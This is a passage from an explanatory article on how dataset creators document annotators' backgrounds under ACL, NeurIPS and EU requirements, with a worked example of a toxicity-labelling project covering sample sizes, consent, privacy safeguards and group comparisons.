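| ACL checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NeurIPS checklist (2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
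| NeurIPS dataset metadata (2026) | Language and location | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, under "biases" |

"No" means that the form has no specific question on the subject, though developers can always add the information. None of the forms requires developers to release each annotator's traits alongside that person's labels. Outsiders would need this data to compare how different groups labelled.

### The CrowdWorkSheets questions

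In 2021, Denton and colleagues suggested that developers consider publishing aggregate statistics on their annotators. The following year, Díaz and colleagues expanded such suggestions into 25 questions, arranged by stage of the work: designing the task, selecting annotators, choosing a platform, analysing the labels, and releasing and maintaining the dataset.

The first stage includes the question "What assumptions do you make about annotators?" In the second, developers say whether they favoured or screened out certain perspectives, and whether they used demographics to select annotators. They also consider which communities a model trained on the data might affect, and answer "Are these communities represented in your annotator pool?"

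Two other questions at this stage deal most directly with positionality. The first reads, "If you have any aggregated sociodemographic statistics about your annotator pool, please describe." Because of the "if", developers who never asked annotators about themselves can skip it. The second requires developers to say whether they have "reason to believe" that annotators' sociodemographic characteristics "may have impacted how they annotated the data", and to explain why or why not. Even a team that collected no demographics has to give an opinion, which readers can then question.

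Díaz and colleagues illustrate the form with an imaginary team that wants toxicity labels for 20,000 English-language tweets. The team recruits people who have experienced online harassment, aims for a rough gender balance, and makes sure at least 10 per cent of annotators are over 65. It sets no targets for race or ethnicity because the annotators come from several regions. Asked whether identity affected the labels, the team answers that people who have experienced harassment may be more likely to call a tweet toxic.

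That answer is a prediction that the developers could have written before anyone labelled a tweet. At the analysis stage, they separately state whether they examined patterns of disagreement and what they found. Readers need both answers to tell whether an effect was measured or only expected.

The example also shows how the question about excluded perspectives can reveal a filter that readers might otherwise never learn about. The imaginary team does not want annotators who take part in hateful online communities, so it picks several tweets that its members all consider unambiguously toxic and removes anyone who labels them otherwise. Knowing this, readers can ask who was on the team and whether other people would have found the same tweets unambiguous.

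The imaginary team tells annotators that it will collect demographics to compare groups, and that it has taken steps to prevent anyone from linking their answers to those details.

### Documenting production with data workers

The forms above are mostly for developers, who may know little about what happened at an outsourcing company. In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli and colleagues proposed documenting how people produce a dataset as well as what it contains, and designing the documentation with data workers. They worked with annotation companies in Bulgaria and Argentina for two and a half years, conducting 33 interviews and five design workshops.

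They describe the resulting documentation as a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that different groups can use for their own purposes while its core content stays the same. For example, an annotator might consult a project record to find out what the client meant by a category, while the client might use it to check how the team had handled difficult cases. In the petrol station project that Miceli's team had observed in Buenos Aires, such a record could have shown who decided whether an SUV counted as a car.

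Involving people in documentation doesn't always give them much influence over it. *Power to the People?* (2022) examines the Data Cards Playbook, a set of group activities for planning and improving a Data Card. The paper finds some value in how the activities encourage reflection and useful criticism. But it notes that their main purpose is to improve the dataset, so participants are given predefined roles and clear tasks. Workers have more say over what belongs in the record when they help design it.

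A production record doesn't replace information about annotators' backgrounds. If the record shows how often a reviewer overruled an annotator, a manager could use it to judge that annotator's performance.

### The ACL checklist

Developers can ignore a voluntary form, but authors who submit papers to ACL conferences have to complete a checklist. ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles peer review for these conferences, publishes the questions. Authors who used human annotators state whether their paper includes:

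- the full instructions, with any warnings about risks
- how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live
- whether and how they obtained consent
- whether an ethics board approved the work or exempted it
- the "basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotator population"

The guidance under the last question, D5, is confusing because it recommends a data statement describing the "author population that is the source of the data", which would usually mean the people who wrote the texts. A team that labelled tweets could follow this advice by describing only the Twitter users and not the annotators. The guidance also says that researchers should explain whether people reported their own characteristics or the researchers inferred them, and that self-reporting is preferable.

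Authors who answer "yes" give the section of the paper that contains the information, and those who answer "no" must justify their answer. ACL Rolling Review says that a "no" is not a reason to reject a paper, though editors will reject submissions without review if the authors systematically fail to give sections or justifications. A team can therefore meet the requirement by writing that it did not ask annotators about themselves and giving a reason, such as protecting their privacy.

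Until 2025, readers of a published paper did not routinely see these answers. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), completed checklists have appeared with accepted papers since that year's EMNLP conference and do not count towards the page limit. Future audits could use the justifications to distinguish teams that never collected demographics from teams that collected but withheld them. Neither answer requires authors to publish the demographics.

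### What NeurIPS requires

The ACL checklist is largely based on one that NeurIPS (2021) introduced the year before, which drew partly on Datasheets for Datasets. But the NeurIPS checklist for 2026 has no equivalent of question D5. One of its 16 questions covers the instructions and pay that authors gave to crowdworkers and other participants, and another covers risks and ethics approval. Under the guidelines, workers should receive at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. Authors who release a new dataset must also say whether they documented it well. The guidelines call for a structured template, but authors can choose one that has no question about annotators' identities, such as Datasheets for Datasets.

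NeurIPS also lets authors answer "N/A", which can mean that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, but they have to add a sentence or two of justification.

The rules for datasets are stricter. In May 2026, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission to that track must include "responsible AI" fields. Authors enter these in a Croissant file, a standard description of a dataset that software can read.

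MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines a field for annotators' demographics and another where developers can describe systematic disagreement between demographic groups. Both hold free text, so a program can find the entries but cannot easily compare annotators' ages across datasets. The specification also spells the demographics field's name two ways, so software that searches for one spelling could miss the other.

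An early version of the 2026 NeurIPS guidelines listed annotator demographics among the fields authors should complete where relevant. The later version requires fewer fields, and annotator demographics is not among them. Authors instead describe the "human teams" that collected, annotated or processed the data, along with the labelling instructions, quality checks and any agreement scores. NeurIPS warns that leaving out the required fields may be grounds for rejection.

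NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool for filling in the file, has more detailed questions. It asks for the teams' institutions, language background and location, and, if they were crowdworkers, for the platform, screening criteria and pay. Under "biases", authors consider whether a homogeneous group did the annotation and how this might affect a model. The tool discourages vague statements such as "the dataset may contain demographic bias". In its better example, authors report that most annotators came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, that a majority had higher education, and that this affected their judgements of quality.

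Age, gender, religion and politics appear elsewhere in the tool, in a list of sensitive information that the dataset itself might contain. An author could fill in that part without considering the annotators. A separate validation tool checks that the file is complete and correctly formatted, but a reviewer would have to read the entries to see whether they describe the annotators adequately. The metadata rules apply only to papers that contribute a dataset, so a team that pays people to compare its new chatbot with an older one, and releases no data, has to complete only the general checklist.

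### EU disclosure rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, mainly covers where the data came from and has no field for annotators' backgrounds. Providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation, which is for regulators rather than the public. It covers labelling procedures where relevant, but the Act does not list labellers' demographics among its contents.

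MLCommons presents its vocabulary as one way to record what the AI Act requires. But it lists annotators' demographics under data labelling, separately from the fields it considers relevant to legal compliance.

### Did the ACL checklist improve reporting?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting changed when the ACL checklist arrived. They took their score for each annotation task, the share of applicable details reported, and fitted an interrupted time series, a method that compares the trend before an event with the trend after it:

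score = a + b × time + c × after + d × (time × after)

"After" is 0 for papers before 2022 and 1 for later ones. If time is counted in years from 2022, *b* is the yearly improvement before the checklist, *c* is any immediate jump in 2022, and *d* is the change in the yearly improvement from then on.

Suppose, for illustration, that the average score was 0.49 in 2021 and had been rising by 0.03 a year. On that trend it would reach 0.52 in 2022 and 0.61 in 2025. If the actual scores in those years were 0.53 and 0.56, *c* would be 0.01 and *d* would be −0.02. Reporting would have been slightly above the old trend in 2022 and kept improving after that, but more slowly than before.

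Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and modestly in 2022, then improved more slowly than expected from the earlier trend. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

They suggest the checklist may have formalised habits researchers were already adopting. Some authors may also have learned of the new standards from the NeurIPS checklist in 2021, when reporting rose sharply for some kinds of study. Other documents support this explanation. ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for its 2021 conference already told authors to describe how they had ensured fair pay for annotators. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021), the new checklist replaced separate ones on ethics and reproducibility. The years before 2022 therefore do not show how authors behave without a checklist.

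The changing mix of papers cannot fully explain why average reporting about annotators levelled off. After 2022, more papers used people to judge a model's output, and such papers generally report less about their annotators. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting levelled off at about the same time in these papers and in papers that built datasets.

They also compared three conferences. ACL and NAACL began with lower scores than EMNLP but improved faster before 2022, and all three later settled at similar levels. The researchers suggest the checklist may have made reporting more uniform. This is possible, but ACL and NAACL were already catching up before it existed.

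The test cannot show whether the checklist helped, harmed or did nothing, because every conference in the study adopted it, leaving no comparison group. The expected scores after 2022 extend a trend of only four years, and a score that cannot exceed 1 has to level off eventually. If improvement was about to slow anyway, the checklist might even have kept reporting higher than it would otherwise have been. The starting date is also approximate, because conferences adopted the checklist at different times and some papers published in 2022 were probably submitted before it existed.

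Nor does the result say much about question D5. The score covers all annotation reporting, including pay, training, guidelines and the number of items. Demographics such as age and gender count only for the 543 tasks on subjective topics, out of 2,667 in all. Suppose that 21 details apply to each of these tasks, five of them demographic. If every author went from reporting none of the five to reporting all of them, the average score across all tasks would rise by only:

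543/2,667 × 5/21 ≈ 0.05

The rise would be somewhat larger if fewer of the other details applied, but even full reporting of demographics could look like a modest improvement, and a small real gain would be almost undetectable. Authors reported annotators' ages and genders more often after 2022, but comparing two four-year periods cannot show whether the change began with the checklist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues have released their data and code, so other researchers could run the yearly analysis on age and gender alone.

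## How to document annotators' backgrounds, step by step

Many projects can afford to ask 500 annotators about their backgrounds, which costs about $625. But finding out how one group judges a single comment takes almost 100 people from that group, and few projects can pay for that on every comment. A requester therefore needs to decide before recruiting which groups to compare, and on which comments.

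A hypothetical project shows how these decisions fit together. A team at a British university wants to publish just over 10,000 toxicity-labelled comments from the lifestyle pages of a news site, including the complaint about the aunties.

### Step 1: Choose descriptive or prescriptive annotation

Röttger and colleagues advise requesters to base this choice on how people will use the dataset. This team wants to study what readers find toxic, so it chooses descriptive annotation and asks annotators for their own judgement.

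The team should therefore keep disagreements in the data, though many dataset creators settle them. Of the hate speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 48 used a simple majority vote, 27 brought in extra annotators, and nine threw away items on which annotators disagreed, which here would delete the comment about the aunties.

The team models its instructions on the imaginary project that Díaz and colleagues describe in CrowdWorkSheets. That project uses an existing definition of a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". The imaginary team's members label 50 items each to find problems, then run small pilots with different wordings and keep the one that confuses people least. They also tell annotators that they expect a variety of answers, which should discourage people from guessing what the requester wants.

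### Step 2: Choose attributes by predicting their effect

For each attribute, the team writes down how it could affect the labels. If nobody can think of a way, the team does not ask about that attribute.

| Attribute | How it could affect the labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with relatives in childhood | People who grew up around relatives may read complaints about them as affectionate | Ask |
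| Age | Older and younger readers may differ over slang and swearing | Ask, in three bands |
| Gender | Many of the comments judge brides and mothers | Ask |
| Ethnicity | Some comments mock particular groups' weddings | Ask, with explicit consent |
| Religion | Some comments mock religious ceremonies | Do not ask, because most groups would be too small to compare or protect |
| Income | No prediction | Do not ask |

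Requesters seldom ask annotators about experience as specific as contact with relatives. In *Web(er) of Hate*, 33 datasets included annotators' ages and 33 included their genders, but only seven included their experience with the subject, social media or online abuse.

An attribute like this also needs a definition, since "a close family" means different things to different people. The team settles on the question "Before you were 16, did you usually see relatives from outside your household at least once a week?" Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, recommend that dataset creators select the variables most relevant to the task, state how they measured each one, and explain why they left out other plausible ones. They reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators had presented them as more diverse, and found that only 52.9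 per cent explicitly justified the need for diverse data.

### Step 3: Recruit enough people for the comparisons

The team first decides whose views the labels should represent. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. The lifestyle comments have a broader audience, so the team recruits adults living in the UK through a crowdwork platform.

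How many it needs depends on what it wants to estimate. Suppose it wants to know what percentage of one group would call a particular comment toxic. For a random sample, the number of people needed at 95 per cent confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here *p* is the proportion who would say "toxic". The formula gives the largest answer when the group splits evenly, so a cautious team sets *p* to 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points:

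n = 3.84 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

If 90 per cent of the group would give the same answer, 35 people would be enough. This fits the rule of thumb in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) that tasks with more expected disagreement need larger samples. Crowdworkers are not a random sample of the public, so the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

Comparing two groups takes more people, because both percentages are uncertain. With 96 people in each group, the margin on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take 192 people in each group.

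Combining attributes soon makes this impractical. Two genders, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations, so recruiting 96 people from each would mean 2,304 people labelling the same comment. If a label takes 15 seconds and the team pays $15 an hour, each label costs 6.25 cents. Labelling one comment would cost $144, and labelling 10,000 would cost $1.44 million.

With only a few labels per comment, many comments get none from a small group. If a group makes up 10 per cent of annotators and the team assigns five people at random to each comment, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is:

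0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

*NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a method for separating genuine disagreement from careless work. In simulations, the method needed more annotations per item to recover the opinions of smaller groups.

The team therefore divides the work in two. For the main dataset of 10,000 comments, 500 annotators label 100 each, which gives every comment five labels. The team then selects another 200 comments as a comparison set, 100 at random and 100 about relatives, including the one about the aunties. It invites 96 annotators who saw relatives weekly as children and 96 who did not, and each labels all 200 comments.

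The main dataset needs 50,000 labels, which cost $3,125. The comparison set needs 38,400, which cost $2,400. Pilots, quality checks and platform fees are extra.

Other research supports collecting many labels on a few items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to study how to divide a fixed budget when comparing two AI models, and found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer responses on more items. Comparing groups of annotators is a different problem, but it also depends on knowing how much answers to each item vary.

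### What smaller projects can do

A team with less money can limit the comparison to two groups and accept a wider margin of error. With 24 people in each group, the margin for each group's percentage is 20 points, and labelling costs $3 per comment, or $150 for 50 comments. Groups this small would reveal only very large differences on particular comments.

Another option is to study the dataset as a whole. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, examined polarization, where annotators' answers cluster around two or more separate points on the scale. They asked how many annotators a researcher needs to link polarization to groups such as men and women. Beyond 20 annotators per comment, the estimates improved very little. At 6.25 cents a label, 20 annotators cost $1.25 per comment.

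This approach can show that gender helps explain the divisions in a dataset, but not which comments are responsible. The evidence for the figure of 20 is also narrow, because only two datasets, both related collections of chatbot conversations, had many more annotators per item.

A team can also combine a few human labels with many from a language model. Suppose a model predicts that people over 50 would call 30 per cent of the 10,000 comments toxic. The team has people over 50 label a random 200 of them. These people say "toxic" 38 per cent of the time, and the model predicted 31 per cent for the same comments. The model was 7 points too low, so the team corrects its overall estimate:

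30 + (38 − 31) = 37 per cent

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested using human ratings to correct estimates from a language model, with offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. They repeatedly estimated the average rating in three age groups, with a confidence interval around each estimate. When they used only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gave it no examples, 11.7 per cent of the intervals contained the group's real average. With the corrections, 95 per cent did.

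They also tried spending more of the human annotation budget on groups that the model predicted badly. This reduced the average error for people over 50 slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but raised it across all three age groups from 3.9 to 6.0 points. A team that cares equally about every group would therefore have done better with random sampling. With either method, the team must know the human annotators' ages, and it gets averages for the dataset rather than a group's view of the aunties.

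Some comparisons will still need more data than a team can collect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's preferences between chatbots, recommends checking this with a pilot. In its example, 56 per cent of 50 pilot judgements favour one chatbot, which implies that a proper test needs about 731 judgements. A researcher who can collect only 500 should report that the study was too small, and not treat the lack of a clear result as evidence that the chatbots are equally good. Similarly, a team with 20 Black annotators should write that it could not test for a difference, rather than that it found none.

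### Step 4: Ask with consent

Before they accept the task, annotators need to know what the team will do with their personal information. The team's advertisement mentions an optional questionnaire, lists the topics it covers, and explains which answers the team will publish as totals and which it will share with approved researchers.

Annotators fill in the questionnaire after labelling the main dataset, because the experiment by Munir and colleagues suggests that thinking about their background first can change the labels they give. Those who go on to the comparison set start it a week later, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

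The questionnaire takes five minutes, and the team pays for that time even if someone declines every question:

500 × 5/60 hours × $15 = $625

This adds about 11 per cent to the $5,525 that the team spends on labels. A one-minute version would cost $125.

For gender and ethnicity, annotators first describe themselves in their own words, then choose the broad group they want to be counted in. A woman who writes "British Punjabi" can decide whether "Asian or Asian British" fits. Every question has a "prefer not to say" option.

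The team has to report how many people gave no answer, because missing answers make the totals uncertain. Suppose 62 of the 500 annotators choose "Asian or Asian British" and 22 give no answer about ethnicity. The true number in that group could be between 62 and 84, or 12.4 to 16.8 per cent.

CrowdWorkSheets also asks whether annotators can later withdraw their data. The team lets them do so until a stated date before publication, and tells them that it cannot recall copies others have already downloaded.

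### Step 5: Store identity apart from labels

The team keeps three files:

- The label file lists each label with a comment number and a random annotator number.
- The questionnaire file lists the answers about backgrounds under a different set of random numbers.
- The key matches the two sets of numbers to each other and to the annotators' platform accounts.

The people who check work and approve payments can open only the label file. A data manager who has no say over anyone's pay holds the key. This way, the person who pays an annotator doesn't learn her ethnicity, even when she disagrees with everyone else.

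In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), researchers could predict annotators' race and gender from seemingly innocuous survey answers much better than chance. The team therefore gives answers about contact with relatives, which may also look harmless, the same protection as answers about ethnicity.

Each annotator keeps the same number throughout the label file, because the analysis depends on knowing which labels came from the same person. After the withdrawal deadline, the data manager creates a single file that links labels to broad background categories, stores it on a restricted server, and destroys the key.

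### Step 6: Analyse group differences

The team begins with averages on the comparison set. Annotators who saw relatives weekly as children called 31 per cent of the 200 comments toxic, and the others called 36 per cent toxic. Individual annotators' percentages have a standard deviation of 15 points in each group, so the margin on the difference is:

1.96 × √(15²/96 + 15²/96) ≈ 4.2 points

The true difference behind the measured 5 points could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. If the team had treated each group's 19,200 labels as if they came from 19,200 different people, it would have calculated a margin of only 0.9 points.

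Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found a similar problem in comparisons of AI models. Using a toxicity dataset in which the same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments, they simulated a test between a good model and a slightly worse one. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together. Most datasets do not identify annotators across items, so their users cannot make this correction.

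Next the team compares the two groups on individual comments. Forty per cent of the annotators who saw relatives weekly called the comment about the aunties toxic, compared with 60 per cent of the others. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would occur about once in 200 tests. But the team is testing 200 comments, so it should expect about one such gap by chance.

A correction for multiple comparisons guards against this. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use Holm's method, which compares the smallest of 200 p-values with 0.05/200, the next smallest with 0.05/199, and so on until one fails. A comment that divides annotators fairly evenly would need a gap of about 26 points to pass the strictest of these tests, and the comment about the aunties does not pass.

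The team can still learn from the number of large gaps. It shuffles the two group names among the 192 annotators 1,000 times, keeping each person's answers together, and counts the gaps of at least 20 points each time. The real data contain 12 such gaps, while the shuffled data usually contain about one. The groups therefore read some comments differently, but the team cannot be sure that the comment about the aunties is one of them.

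### Step 7: Publish at a level that protects annotators

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which developers release labels. More detail puts annotators at more risk, so each level in the table needs an extra safeguard in addition to the safeguards listed above it.

| Level | What the team releases | What others can learn | Extra safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One merged label per comment | The majority's answer | Describe annotators only in grouped statistics |
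| 2 | The share of annotators who chose each label | Which comments divided people | Use coarse categories, such as three age bands, for any breakdown by group |
| 3 | Each annotator's labels, under a random number | Which annotators are strict, and which ones label alike | Suppress small cells in tables of backgrounds |
| 4 | Each annotator's labels together with their background | How groups differ | Give access only to approved researchers |

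The first level is the most common. Jigsaw released the shares for a set of toxic comments in 2018 and individual annotators' labels for another in 2019.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual annotators' labels with the majority labels on eight tasks from three datasets to see what is lost when labels are merged. The majority label agreed poorly (kappa below 0.3) with 27 of the 82 annotators on whether a text expressed disgust, and with more than 450 of 1,481 on whether a text was positive.

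The researchers had annotators' demographics only for the dataset of positive and negative texts. White annotators' average agreement with the majority label was 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant. They left out groups with fewer than 50 people, such as the two Middle Eastern annotators.

This evidence is stronger for individuals than for groups. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). The published test also implies about 2,390 observations, but the dataset had only 1,481 annotators, so some people may have been counted more than once. That would make the result look more certain than it is. Even the poor agreement with individuals could have another cause, because careless annotators also disagree with the majority.

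The invented team publishes at the third level. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels usually carries little risk when annotators are identified by random numbers and only loosely linked to institutions and times. The paper is about medical professionals, who may have less to fear from a client than crowdworkers do. But the precautions take little work, so the team removes the time of each label and gives annotators new random numbers.

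It also sets a minimum of ten people for any cell in its tables. Suppressing a small cell is not always enough, because readers may be able to work it out by subtraction. Suppose the team reports 258 women, 219 men and 14 people who gave no answer, and leaves out those who described their gender in another way. Anyone can calculate that there were nine:

500 − 258 − 219 − 14 = 9

The team therefore merges the last two groups and reports 23 people who gave another description or no answer.

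Small teams have to merge more categories to avoid groups of one. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes its 25 annotators mostly in grouped figures, with 14 women, 11 men and a mean age of 34. Five people came from each of five backgrounds, such as psychologists and parents of adolescents. But it also lists 19 people with higher education, five students and one person with primary education. Counting the last six together as people who had not completed higher education would have avoided singling out one annotator.

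Researchers who want to compare groups can apply for the linked file (the fourth level). They must agree not to identify anyone, and they work on the team's server. Open release has become riskier because AI agents now make it much easier to identify people in research data, as *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) found with a set of interviews.

### A specimen entry

The team's published description might read as follows. It includes instructions, pay and how the team handled disagreement, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues also want papers to report.

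| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To record which comments on lifestyle articles adults in the UK personally find toxic. |
| Recruitment | 500 adults living in the UK took part through a crowdwork platform in March 2026. The team set no minimum approval rating. |
| Gender | 258 women, 219 men, 23 another description or no answer. |
| Age | 214 aged 18–34, 188 aged 35–54, 87 aged 55 or over, 11 no answer. |
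| Ethnicity | 371 White, 62 Asian or Asian British, 28 Black or Black British, 17 mixed or another group, 22 no answer. Annotators chose their own group. |
| Childhood contact with relatives | 130 weekly, 352 less often, 18 no answer. |
| Instructions | Annotators gave their own judgement, using a short definition of "toxic". Three researchers, all living in England, wrote the instructions. The full text accompanies the data. |
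| Pay | $15 an hour, including the optional questionnaire. The team rejected no work. |
| Labels | Five per comment for 10,000 comments. For 200 further comments, 192 each, half from annotators who had weekly contact with relatives. |
| Quality checks | 12 annotators failed checks on plainly harmless or abusive comments. Their labels remain in the data with a warning. |
| Disagreements | Nobody overruled an annotator. A separate column gives the majority label for the main dataset. |
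| Group differences | In the set of 200, annotators with weekly contact called 31% of comments toxic and the others 36% (difference 5 points, 95% interval 1 to 9). Gaps reached 20 points on 12 comments, against about one expected by chance. The team had too few Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity annotators to compare ethnic groups on single comments. |
| Not collected | Religion, because most groups would have been too small to compare or protect. Income, because the team had no reason to expect an effect. |
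| Access | Individual labels are public under random numbers. Approved researchers can use a file that links them to broad background categories. |

If the team called its annotators "diverse", Zhao and colleagues would require more than this entry, which does not define the word. The team would have to state whether it meant a mix that matches the UK population, equal numbers from each group, or a wide range of opinions about toxicity, because the 500 annotators might meet one definition and fail another. It would also have to justify its recruitment method and explain whom the method misses, such as people who do not use crowdwork platforms.

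They would also expect evidence that the measurements work. To check reliability, the team could ask some annotators the question about relatives again a month later and count how many changed their answers. To check validity, it could compare those answers with answers to a related question, such as how many relatives had lived nearby. If the two sets of answers hardly matched, the first question would probably not be measuring closeness to family. Because quality checks can wrongly flag annotators who disagree as careless, the entry should also record who decided which comments were plainly harmless or abusive.

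All this takes time, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A team that can do only part of it can start with the instructions, the pay, how it handled disagreement and a list of what it did not collect. The team already has this information, and none of it reveals anything about any individual annotator.
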